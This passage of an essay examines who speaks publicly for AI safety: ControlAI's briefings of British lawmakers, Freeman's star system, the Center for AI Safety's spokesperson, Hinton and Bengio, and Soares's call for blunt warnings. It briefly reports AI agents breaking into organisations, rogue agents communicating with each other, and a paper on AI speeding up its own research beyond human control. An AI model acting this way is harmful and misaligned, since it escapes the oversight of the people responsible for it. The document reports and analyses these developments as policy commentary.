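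Leicht also thought a movement would devalue the support that already existed. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He credited opposition from people such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, which looked spontaneous and which politicians took as a sign of a wider mood. If safety funders had visibly organised it, the moratorium's supporters could have called it astroturf, a fake grassroots campaign, and dismissed later signs of public concern in the same way. He also did not expect moderates to gain from having more extreme allies. Research on environmental protest suggests that they can, through what is called the radical flank effect, but only when audiences see the two groups as clearly separate. In AI safety, the same funders would often be paying for both.

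Leicht would rather have narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse imagery. Artists could organise in the same way over copyright, and workers over jobs.

The attack Leicht predicted arrived a year later. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) traced the Sanders bill to the British campaign group ControlAI and its backer Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. ControlAI's role was already public. RedState was quoting a Time article, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), which had named the group as the author of a similar British bill and a consultant on the American one. The episode only partly fits Leicht's prediction, because ControlAI briefs lawmakers and drafts legislation, which is much closer to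 quiet influence than to a street movement. Such private work may be easier to portray as a plot than a public march is.

ControlAI also has a partial answer to the problem of demands going out of date. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, ControlAI's British bill defines superintelligence by a system's ability to seriously damage national security. That definition won't expire when the next model appears, but a regulator would have to judge a system's abilities before anyone had finished building it.

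### ControlAI and the British Parliament

Since late 2024 ControlAI has tested whether talking plainly about extinction puts powerful people off. It makes videos with online creators, and its staff also write to parliamentarians they have never met, brief them in private and ask them to sign a public statement. One adviser had briefed more than 70 by mid-May 2025 (García Martínez, 2025, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*). By 5 May 2026, on lgonza's count, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between Commons and Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, so many others must have signed without one.

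lgonza and a co-author rank this among the fastest campaigns of its kind. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, a conflict of interest they declare, and the ranking depends on what one counts. ControlAI had signed up roughly 46 MPs in sixteen months, or nearer twenty if the clock starts in September 2024, the date of the first briefings in ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, got 87 MPs in about a year. It had majority support and a friendly press from the start, though, while ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says many lawmakers had never heard of the danger before the meeting.

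Legislators will evidently keep listening to a blunt message. But signing the statement carried little political risk, because the government had already promised the binding regulation it asked for, and about half of the Westminster signatories sit in the Lords and do not face election. Legislators who take up the issue themselves would be better evidence, and a few have. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Luciana Berger leading the effort in the Lords, and the former defence secretary Des Browne (2026) has argued in print for a ban. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported in November that the Welsh MP was about to take the subject to the Commons. Private lobbying has thus given the AI safety side several public voices,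 all of whom already had a platform.

The AI safety field has not yet secured a law through quiet influence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills of this type rarely pass in any case.

ControlAI also faced companies with far better access. Over roughly the same period, lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is a little unfair, because ControlAI was targeting backbenchers. Even so, safety advocates who rely only on private meetings are competing where the companies are strongest.

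The best recent evidence for quiet influence came on 30 November 2026, when Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point and might outrun human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his view to conversations with lab heads and with the AI Security Institute, a government body of technical experts set up in 2023. He created a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20's agenda. Experts inside government had influenced the prime minister as no petition had. But this followed a summer of break-ins and an autumn of public alarm, and it is hard to know whether he would have acted on the same briefing a year earlier. The institute still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which is why the Commons committee wanted a separate regulator with the legal power to halt dangerous training.

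## The case that a field without chosen leaders gets the ones the press picks

If a field prefers private briefings and doesn't appoint a spokesperson, reporters will still find one, because they have to quote somebody. They call whoever seems closest to the role. On this view, the AI safety field has always had spokespeople but has had no say in who they are or when they stop.

### Freeman's star system

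The argument comes from the American women's liberation movement. Around 1970 many of its groups rejected formal leadership, which their members associated with the kind of control they were trying to escape. Jo Freeman, a member of the movement, described the results in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972). She thought leaderless groups worked well while women met to talk about their lives, but badly once they wanted to get something done.

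Freeman began by arguing that every group has a structure. Friends who are also political allies talk between meetings and consult each other before a decision, so they gain more power than everyone else. She called such a circle an elite. She didn't think elites were conspiracies or necessarily bad, but the other members had never given them their power and so could not take it back. She also distinguished power from fame. A well-known woman might have no influence inside the movement, while the cleverest elites avoided publicity because it would let people watch them.

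Women in the movement became famous through what Freeman called the "star" system. The public expects a political group to make decisions and send someone to explain them, so reporters want the group's view and have little interest in one member's. Freeman knew of only three ways to find out what a large group of people thinks: a vote, an opinion survey, or a meeting that picks spokespeople. The movement used none of them, so reporters turned to women who had already attracted public attention. These women usually said they represented nobody, but reporters had nobody else to ask and treated them as spokespeople.

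Other members resented this, since they had not chosen these women, and some attacked them viciously. Freeman thought the attacks made things worse. The press had made the women stars and only the press could end that, so the movement could influence them only through their own sense of loyalty. Enough abuse drove them either to leave, often bitterly, or to carry on in public without caring what the movement thought, and so produced the individualism that members had accused them of.

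Freeman proposed seven principles as a remedy. Members should democratically choose people for specific tasks, and those people should answer to the members who chose them. A group should spread authority widely, rotate jobs at a sensible pace, and assign them by ability and interest instead of popularity. It should also share information and resources with everyone. A spokesperson chosen this way would have a limited brief and a limited term, which the members could cut short.

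Cathy Levine, another member of the movement, replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974) that Freeman had written in good faith but had distorted and maligned the leaderless approach. Freeman's essay is also one participant's account of one movement. Freeman did not count how many women the press had turned into stars, or how many of those women other members had driven out.

### Whom reporters choose

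Todd Gitlin, a sociologist and former president of Students for a Democratic Society, described a similar process in the student movement against the Vietnam War. In *The Whole World Is Watching* (1980), he argued that reporters turned some of the movement's leaders into celebrities, favouring the flamboyant ones. These leaders did not depend on the members for their fame, so they had less and less reason to answer to them. The movement's distrust of leadership contributed to this, because an organisation that won't give its leaders clear authority has little basis for holding them to account.

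Scientists are a different case, since people don't expect a scientific field to choose a leader. In *The Visible Scientists* (1977), Rae Goodell asked why the American press kept going back to a few of them, such as Margaret Mead, Linus Pauling and Paul Ehrlich. She found that they tended to work on a hot topic, attract controversy, speak well, and have a colourful image and a credible scientific reputation.

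Freeman explains why reporters will treat someone as a spokesperson, and Goodell helps to explain whom they choose. Freeman's mechanism does not predict a shortage of spokespeople in AI safety, because the women's movement had plenty of stars. If the AI safety side has few, a likelier reason is that few of its members have the qualities Goodell listed. A policy researcher who gives careful answers about testing regimes may have an excellent reputation, but she is not colourful or controversial.

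Reporters' preference for individuals may also explain why the field's collective statements can have less effect than one person's actions. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who worked at the frontier labs, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, put their names to a letter that urged Washington to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) counts the letter among the precedents that had less effect than Jacob Coxon's resignation two months later. The letter was much better evidence of what people inside the labs think than Coxon's posts were, but a television programme can't interview all of its signatories.

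### Freeman's argument applied to AI safety

In 2026 a writer who had spent time inside and outside the field's main research circles applied Freeman's argument to AI safety and effective altruism. Effective altruists once looked to philosophers such as Peter Singer, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and people in AI safety followed the essays of Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The writer thought nobody had comparable authority any more, partly because of the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and leading effective altruist donor whose fraud came to light in 2022. Rationalists also have a maxim, *nihil supernum* ("nothing above"), meaning that each person must take final responsibility for their own decisions. The writer accepted it as a moral principle but thought it a poor way to organise a community.

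Informal power had filled the gap, as Freeman would have expected. By the writer's estimate, the funder Coefficient Giving supplied more than half the field's money. Anthropic influenced which research became popular, and people gained standing by working there and even more by turning down a job there. A network of researchers around Constellation, a research centre that began as a group of friends sharing an office, had a large say in whose work counted as legitimate. Someone could gain influence there by talking to the right people at lunch. None of these organisations had claimed to lead anything. The writer thought much of their influence was deserved but complained that nobody could hold them to account for it.

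The funders' influence, at least, is plausible. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into the inside game over a decade, which helped many people get their jobs. People who owe their careers to a funder have good reason to care what it thinks, even if it never tells them what to do.

The argument about stars is weaker. The writer only guessed that Anthropic's employees resent being blamed for the demands of "doomers" and that Coefficient Giving's leaders resent being tied to effective altruism. These people are also not stars in Freeman's sense, since reporters would call Anthropic about AI even if the AI safety field did not exist.

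The writer proposed explicit, formal leadership but gave few details of how it would work. The writer considered this urgent because Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public, which would bring an enormous amount of new money into the field and strengthen whoever already had informal power. Another fear was that someone as untrustworthy as Bankman-Fried might fill the vacancy. That risk could equally count against having a leader, since an official leader's disgrace would damage everyone who had endorsed them.

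Readers' replies ranged from jokes to a plan for choosing leaders. One looked forward to a sequel about running for "the AI Safety Presidency". Another quoted Samuel's biblical warning to the Israelites when they asked for a king. The most detailed reply proposed giving leaders a clearly defined mandate, short terms tied to the pace of AI progress, and a duty to represent the field's different factions. Organisers would survey people's opinions and use a statistical method to sort respondents into about five groups with similar views. Because the groups could be drawn in many ways, the organisers would produce ten versions and let people argue over which was most reasonable. The winning version would be the basis for a small parliament or board.

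This procedure has the merit of starting with a survey, one of Freeman's three ways of finding out what a group thinks. But it doesn't settle who may take part, and it gives the parliament no power. Freeman's groups controlled their own tasks and resources, so they could take a job away from someone who did it badly. A president of AI safety could not redirect Coefficient Giving's grants or edit Anthropic's press releases, and reporters could ignore the president and interview someone they found more interesting.

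### The Center for AI Safety's spokesperson

Individual organisations can choose a spokesperson, which the field as a whole has not done. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its "national spokesperson" in May 2025 and later dismissed him. Freeman's movement lacked the power to appoint or dismiss its spokespeople.

The Center for AI Safety announced that he would start a network of podcasts that used humour and parental instinct to reach people who did not follow policy debates. He would also oversee video advertisements, work with online influencers, organise community events and give interviews. The announcement quoted him as saying that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered", and that "this needs to stop".

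He apparently held the post for less than three months. *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, a job advertisement the AI Risk Network wrote before mid-July 2025, already calls him president of that organisation, which makes podcasts about AI risk for families. The best available account of his departure is still second-hand. In the thread that dirk started about the dismissal, one participant wrote that someone had circulated a compilation of awkward clips from his show. Another thought the Center's own tweet about the matter could only mean that the Center was bowing to pressure, or that it had not known Sherman would talk like this and considered it a reason to fire him.

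The Center seems to have had little reason to be surprised. Sherman had been recording a podcast for about 18 months when the Center hired him. In October 2024 he had interviewed Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, for an episode called "Go to Jail to Stop AI", and that December he released a documentary made with the group. As one participant in the thread put it, the Center should not have hired him if it was going to fire him for such remarks.

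Others in the thread saw a conflict between the two things the Center needed from him. One thought the Center was one of perhaps two organisations that spoke openly about extinction and were still respectable enough to attract large donors while pushing for legislation. An employee who predicted that the public would attack AI labs could make its work with lawmakers much harder. Another wanted people to say what Sherman had said, but perhaps from a different organisation. A third thought the remarks were dangerous wherever he made them, because a public speaker also reaches unstable people who might hear encouragement.

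That last worry looked less hypothetical in November 2025, when Stop AI announced that it had expelled Kirchner, saying he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. He disappeared, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a long-standing critic of the AI safety side, reports that Sherman then deleted both the interview and the documentary. Sherman also publicly urged Kirchner not to do anything violent, warning that it would have terrible consequences "for the movement". He had apparently left the Center months earlier, but he still spoke as someone with a stake in the movement's reputation.

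The Center could take away Sherman's title, but he kept the audience he had built before it hired him, and he went on broadcasting. Because it had appointed him, the Center could at least say that he no longer spoke for it.

After Sherman, the Center for AI Safety filled the role differently. The brief it published for Rochelle Nadhiri in June 2026 covers media relations, "narrative strategy" and public-facing communications. As described, her job is to manage the Center's message, whereas Sherman was hired largely to deliver it. An executive who organises other people's interviews is less likely to embarrass her employer, but also less likely to become well known to the public.

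### Whether the field agrees enough to be represented

One person who replied to the proposal for formal leadership asked whether people who want to pause or ban AI belong to the same community as people who want to align and understand it. If they don't, no honest procedure could produce one person to speak for both groups.

The best attempt to map these disagreements is now rather old. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR AI published in 2024, draws on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven at least partly accepted the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human power. Four expected AI progress to become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely.

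The experts disagreed most about what the field had done wrong. Some thought it had put people off with weird or extreme views, or relied too much on theory. Others blamed it for supporting the leading AI companies and so speeding up the race between them. Some thought calling for a pause had been unhelpful, while others regretted that the field had ignored policy for so long. Many of them criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was co-founded by Yudkowsky, the field's earliest public voice. Their criticism is roughly the resentment Freeman described.

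These interviews can't show how common each opinion was. The interviewer looked for people with different views, which would make the field seem more divided than it is, but nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, which would have the opposite effect. The counts are also minimums because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so the ten people who did not endorse the takeover story had not necessarily rejected it.

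The populist turn against AI caused further strain in 2026. After Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres, Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that "traditional AI safety folks" were not getting quite what they might have hoped for from it. Feelings are stronger at the fringes, where Stop AI has called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer", although he runs LessWrong, the site where much of the case for fearing extinction was first worked out.

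The July letter suggests that disagreement over a pause has narrowed somewhat. By then, senior people at the labs were asking the government to help pace development, only a couple of years after some experts had listed advocating a pause among the field's mistakes. But they were asking for the tools to slow down, which is a much smaller request than asking everyone to stop.

A spokesperson could represent the field despite its disagreements about forecasts. She could truthfully tell a reporter that most of these experts consider AI an existential threat but differ on how the catastrophe would happen. It would be harder to speak for them on what the government should do. If she calls for a pause, she misrepresents the people who think a pause would do harm. If she calls only for testing and transparency, PauseAI will say that she has given up the main demand. She could describe both positions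 fairly, but then she would sound more like a professor than an advocate, and the reporter might well call someone else.

Freeman thought a formally organised group was often healthiest when two or more factions competed openly for power, because the other members could then choose between them. Political parties and trade unions survive bitter internal arguments this way. But this works only if the losers accept the result, and they usually do because they would lose something by leaving. Someone who lost an election for AI safety spokesperson could ignore the result and keep the same employer, donors and online followers.

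Smaller groups are better placed because they can choose members who share a demand and expel those who break the rules. PauseAI and Stop AI both faced questions after an attack on Sam Altman in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Stop AI then announced that it had removed Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, its other main organiser. Reporters will keep associating such people with the wider cause, but a group with members and rules can at least say who belongs to it and who speaks for it.

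## The case for leaving it to eminent scientists

The AI safety field cannot elect a spokesperson, but eminent scientists can still speak for it. Scientists get their authority from prizes, citations and the judgement of other scientists, and they keep it whether or not AI safety campaigners like what they say. On this view, a warning has the most influence when it comes from someone who understands the technology and earns nothing by exaggerating its power.

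In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, the Future of Life Institute tells readers to treat forecasts from AI companies' employees sceptically because the companies gain from hype. It then adds that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also think superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. Audiences seem to favour academics too, since respondents in the survey Sanchis used trusted them most on AI.

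### How Hinton and Bengio became public voices

Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Google bought his start-up in 2013, and he held a senior post there for the next ten years while keeping his university post. He left in 2023 because he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). He won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. The prize was for old research and added nothing to his knowledge of the risk, but the international press now regularly calls him a Nobel laureate as well as the "godfather of AI", as HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) points out.

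He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10–20%. But he told the Guardian in October 2026 that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said nobody would board a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing.

Bengio, a professor in Montreal, spends more time on remedies than Hinton, who mostly tells the public how badly things could go. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer kinds of AI. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, he wants new systems to be "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by accident or through misuse. His message is more hopeful than Hinton's but harder to fit into a short interview.

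They also disagreed at first about slowing down. In March 2023, Bengio signed a letter calling for a pause. Hinton did not, and he told CNN that if Americans stopped working on AI, people in China would carry on. By September 2026 he was telling reporters "We need to slow down", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

### How joint statements borrow authority

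Most people will never work through the argument for AI risk, but they can see who has signed a statement about it. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company a few months later. The letter made headlines but, according to The Decoder, had no effect on the industry's pace. Signing it also meant endorsing a pause, which someone like Hinton could consider unrealistic even if he shared the concern about AI risk.

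Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* proposed no remedy. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might overcome this. A short text also gives a cautious professor less to object to, and this one includes no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen.

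The Center also wanted to create "common knowledge", which in philosophy and game theory means that everyone in a group knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In early 2023, many AI researchers may have worried about extinction but assumed their colleagues would think them odd for mentioning it. Each of them could have learned from a confidential survey how many others agreed. With a public list, they also knew that their colleagues and employers had seen the same names, which should have made the subject less awkward to raise.

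The list is weaker as evidence of what scientists believe, because it doesn't record who declined to sign. Some signatories also had a commercial interest in AI. The Center sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and put Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the scientists. Several of the professors also worked for labs. Roger Grosse, for example, gave his affiliations as the University of Toronto and Anthropic.

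Company heads were less willing to sign a statement that called for binding rules. In September 2025 more than 200 people called for an international agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross. Jackson (2025), in *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, noted that Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman had each backed one of the 2023 texts but did not sign this one. Ten Nobel laureates did sign, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* described the call as unlikely to change policy, largely because the US government opposed such agreements.

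Universities rely on scientists' reputations in a similar way. When Hinton, Bengio and others published a paper in *Science* on extreme AI risks, the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), gave journalists a list of notable co-authors. It described Hinton as the world's most-cited computer scientist and Andrew Yao as China's first winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

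The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is a more institutional voice. It grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and its advisory panel has included people from countries as different as Kenya, Japan and Saudi Arabia. In the foreword to the UK government's interim edition, Bengio said the report aimed to build a shared, science-based understanding of advanced AI, and promised to treat disagreements among experts with "intellectual honesty". The contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology, according to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*.

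Opponents will find it hard to dismiss the International AI Safety Report as the work of one faction. But it makes no policy recommendations, so lawmakers who want to know what to do will have to ask someone else. Often they ask Yoshua Bengio, its chair, who then has to switch from summarising a dispute fairly to taking a side in it. His reputation for fairness may help him argue for that side, though critics could also cite the letters he signs to question his neutrality as chair.

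### Congress and the "intelligence explosion"

On September 16, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders brought Hinton to the Capitol to brief members of both houses in private. The other announced speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, had described the briefing beforehand as bipartisan, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. When reporters asked Hinton afterwards how much time Congress had left, he answered "maybe a year" and added that it would not be much longer, according to NDTV Profit.

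Kennedy took the warning seriously. He told reporters that even a 1% chance of AI becoming an independent species superior to humans would demand attention, but that he did not think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution. SBS News also reports that he had asked the Senate to fast-track a bill to keep AI agents under human control, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it.

HuffPost Greece notes that because this was a briefing and not a hearing, there was no sworn testimony or transcript. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that nine closed forums organised by the Senate's Democratic leader from 2023 gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators, and left the public and press with little understanding of the bills that later stalled. Speaking in a closed room wastes much of a famous scientist's ability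 to reach the public, although Hinton made up for some of this by talking to reporters outside.

Twelve days later he and Bengio were among more than 20 researchers who published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026), on how AI might speed up its own development. They argue that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, but AI systems that could do the same work could be copied and run in parallel, which might add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those systems would help build better successors, which would do research faster still. Years of progress might then take months or less, too fast for governments to respond.

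The authors want governments to see how far companies have automated research, for example by placing auditors inside them. They also want ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, possibly including a speed limit on gains in ability, and plans to prepare society for its effects. They admit it may never happen, since shortages of computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns could all prevent it.

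Alan Chan is the paper's first author, but the news coverage focused on others. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, led with Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, while Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, called Hinton's participation noteworthy in itself. The paper would surely have received less attention under Chan's name alone, though nobody can say how much less.

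Other authors besides Pachocki also worked at AI companies, including Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who is also a vice president at Meta. They wrote in a personal capacity, but their companies have products to sell. Their involvement is useful because some of the strongest evidence comes from inside the companies. One of the main figures comes from Anthropic, which reported that AI did 26% of its AI research in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Outsiders cannot independently measure this. Scientists who leave a company can speak more freely about it, but they gradually lose their first-hand knowledge of what it is doing.

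### LeCun and disagreement between equals

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun thinks today's large language models are overrated and heading for a technical dead end, so he doesn't expect them to become superintelligent. He had no part in the September paper and did not sign the October 13 open letter in which Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he blames the recent security incidents mainly on engineering failures and does not see them as signs of existential risk.

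This disagreement makes it harder to ask the public to trust scientific standing. A viewer who cannot judge the arguments has no obvious reason to believe two of the prizewinners over the third. Campaigners can reply that LeCun is outnumbered, but open letters list only the people who agree with them. They can also point to his years at Meta, though Hinton spent about as long at Google.

A better reply is that the disagreement is itself alarming. If some leading experts think there is a substantial chance of extinction and others think there is almost none, a government that cannot tell who is right should not act as though the chance were zero. That was roughly Kennedy's reasoning, and it does not require ranking the experts by their prizes. But it offers little guidance on how much to give up for safety. If LeCun is right about language models, the world has much more than a year, and an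 emergency halt would sacrifice useful technology for little gain.

The two sides may be closer on immediate policy than on the long-term danger. The October letter called for secure testing and a registry of serious incidents, which would also be sensible responses to engineering failures.

### Prediction and politics

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his 10–20% figure was not grounded in science. Huang sells the chips on which companies train AI, so he is hardly neutral, but Hinton has been wrong before. In 2016 he said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, yet hospitals still employ plenty of them. Hinton replied to Huang, according to Constantin, that people had recently dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's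 all happened".

Neither man's examples settle much. Knowing how a neural network learns helps someone judge what it might do next, but not how soon companies will build a better one or how governments will react. The bus comparison hides this problem because a bus company could estimate its risk from past crashes, and human extinction has no such record. Hinton's argument would still hold if the true figure were 2%, since few people would board a bus with that risk either. His deadline for Congress is easier to discredit. If nothing terrible has happened by the end of 2027, opponents will call "maybe a year" another failed prediction, even though he meant the time left to act, not the date of a disaster.

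Scientific standing doesn't help in party politics either. In the Guardian interview, Hinton called Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" who understood almost nothing about AI. Many people would agree, but Hinton's Nobel Prize gives him no special authority on the subject, and the remark makes it easier for Republicans to treat him as one more opponent of the president. He made it after the briefing that nearly all Republicans skipped, so it cannot explain their absence. A scientist could avoid such trouble by discussing only the science, as the International AI Safety Report tries to do, but then could not ask for a law.

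### Reliance on a few people

Since May 2023, Hinton and Bengio have put their names to the extinction statement, the *Science* paper, the red lines call, a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, the September paper and the October letter. Transformer had already called them "the usual suspects" in 2025. Hinton is in his late seventies, and if he stopped giving interviews, the field would lose one of the few Nobel laureates who helped to invent the technology. Many possible successors, such as Song, have ties to an AI company. The October letter had signatories in 34 countries, so other scientists are willing to sign, but most of them are unknown to the public. Editors and campaigners could change that by putting them forward more often.

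Eminent scientists usually sign a statement and go back to work, while an organisation such as the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety drafts it and gathers the signatures. This suits both sides, because a professor who ran a pressure group would have less time for research and might lose the detachment that made the signature valuable. But passing a law usually takes someone who keeps pressing for it after news coverage has moved on. In December, almost three months into Hinton's "maybe a year", AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described guardrails on AI as something Democrats would have a chance to set when they took control of Congress the following year.

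## The case for blunt warning by those most alarmed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares signed the same 2023 extinction statement as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But according to Datta's (2026) review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they thought the one-sentence statement was a severe understatement. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone, which a listener might not guess from hearing only that reducing the risk of extinction should be "a global priority". On their view, the field lacks strong public voices because most of its members tone down their beliefs in public.

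### Soares's case for courage

Soares is president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published about two and a half months before their book, he urged people in the field, perhaps especially those in AI policy, to say what they believe "loudly and often".

Soares argues that listeners are good at picking up social cues. If a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, they treat the belief as shameful, but they are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as an obvious and serious threat. He thinks she can speak with authority because Nobel laureates, lab heads and the most cited researchers share the concern.

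He recounts a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which a person can do politely. He approves of saying "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" if the speaker believes it. He disapproves when someone who fears superintelligence talks about terrorists with bioweapons instead. He also dislikes the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the stakes are so high. One reader pointed out that people hear such claims all the time and have learned to ignore them.

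As evidence, Soares could share the response to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also approached people they had a faint connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, and most of them endorsed it. Soares acknowledged that this evidence was filtered. Few famous people replied to their cold emails, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The members of Congress who praised the book in private would not yet do so in public.

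Five out of seven is a good result, but nobody sent the same people a milder book, so it can't show that bluntness won them over. An actor or a retired economist also has little to lose by endorsing a book, and the people whose public support mattered most for legislation withheld it.

### The quarrel over SB 1047

Soares criticised friends who had helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill. He summarised it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports, though the bill also required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. He had advised his friends to say explicitly that AI threatens extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

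One of the drafters concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong and that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the biggest technology companies. Both men were talking about AI as an ordinary industry. Soares thought this was natural, because people who believed everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He suspects that listeners notice this mismatch and distrust it.

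Soares conceded that each of them had read the veto as support for what they already believed. Later events in California favour the drafter. In 2025 the same governor signed SB 53, a milder successor to the vetoed bill, and in September 2026 he signed a law on independent auditors that OpenAI supported, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). But neither law would stop a company from building superintelligence, so Soares could fairly answer that the drafters are getting bills passed that don't address the danger.

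Cruz's later behaviour gives Soares more support. In early 2025 the senator asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was. Some of Soares's friends took his dismissive tone as a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Cruz was at least thinking about the right danger. In September 2026 Cruz told a television audience "This is scary stuff" and hoped for progress on a bill about catastrophic risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. But by then AI agents had broken into several organisations, which might have got his attention regardless of how anyone had phrased the warning.

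The replies to Soares's essay came mostly from people who already cared about AI risk, so they are poor evidence of how anyone else would react. One reader offered a useful amendment, agreeing that nobody should sound ashamed but not believing that everyone will die. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would be lying if they talked like Yudkowsky. The reader suggested that people find a position they can state with confidence, such as that the risk is real and society should do much more about it.

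Another reader thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and may find it harder to disagree. Soares answered that he did not want anyone to fake certainty. He was thinking of people who put the risk at 90% but answer a stranger hesitantly because colleagues who put it at 25% might think them overconfident, even though the stranger would presumably find either number appalling.

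### Yudkowsky's public career

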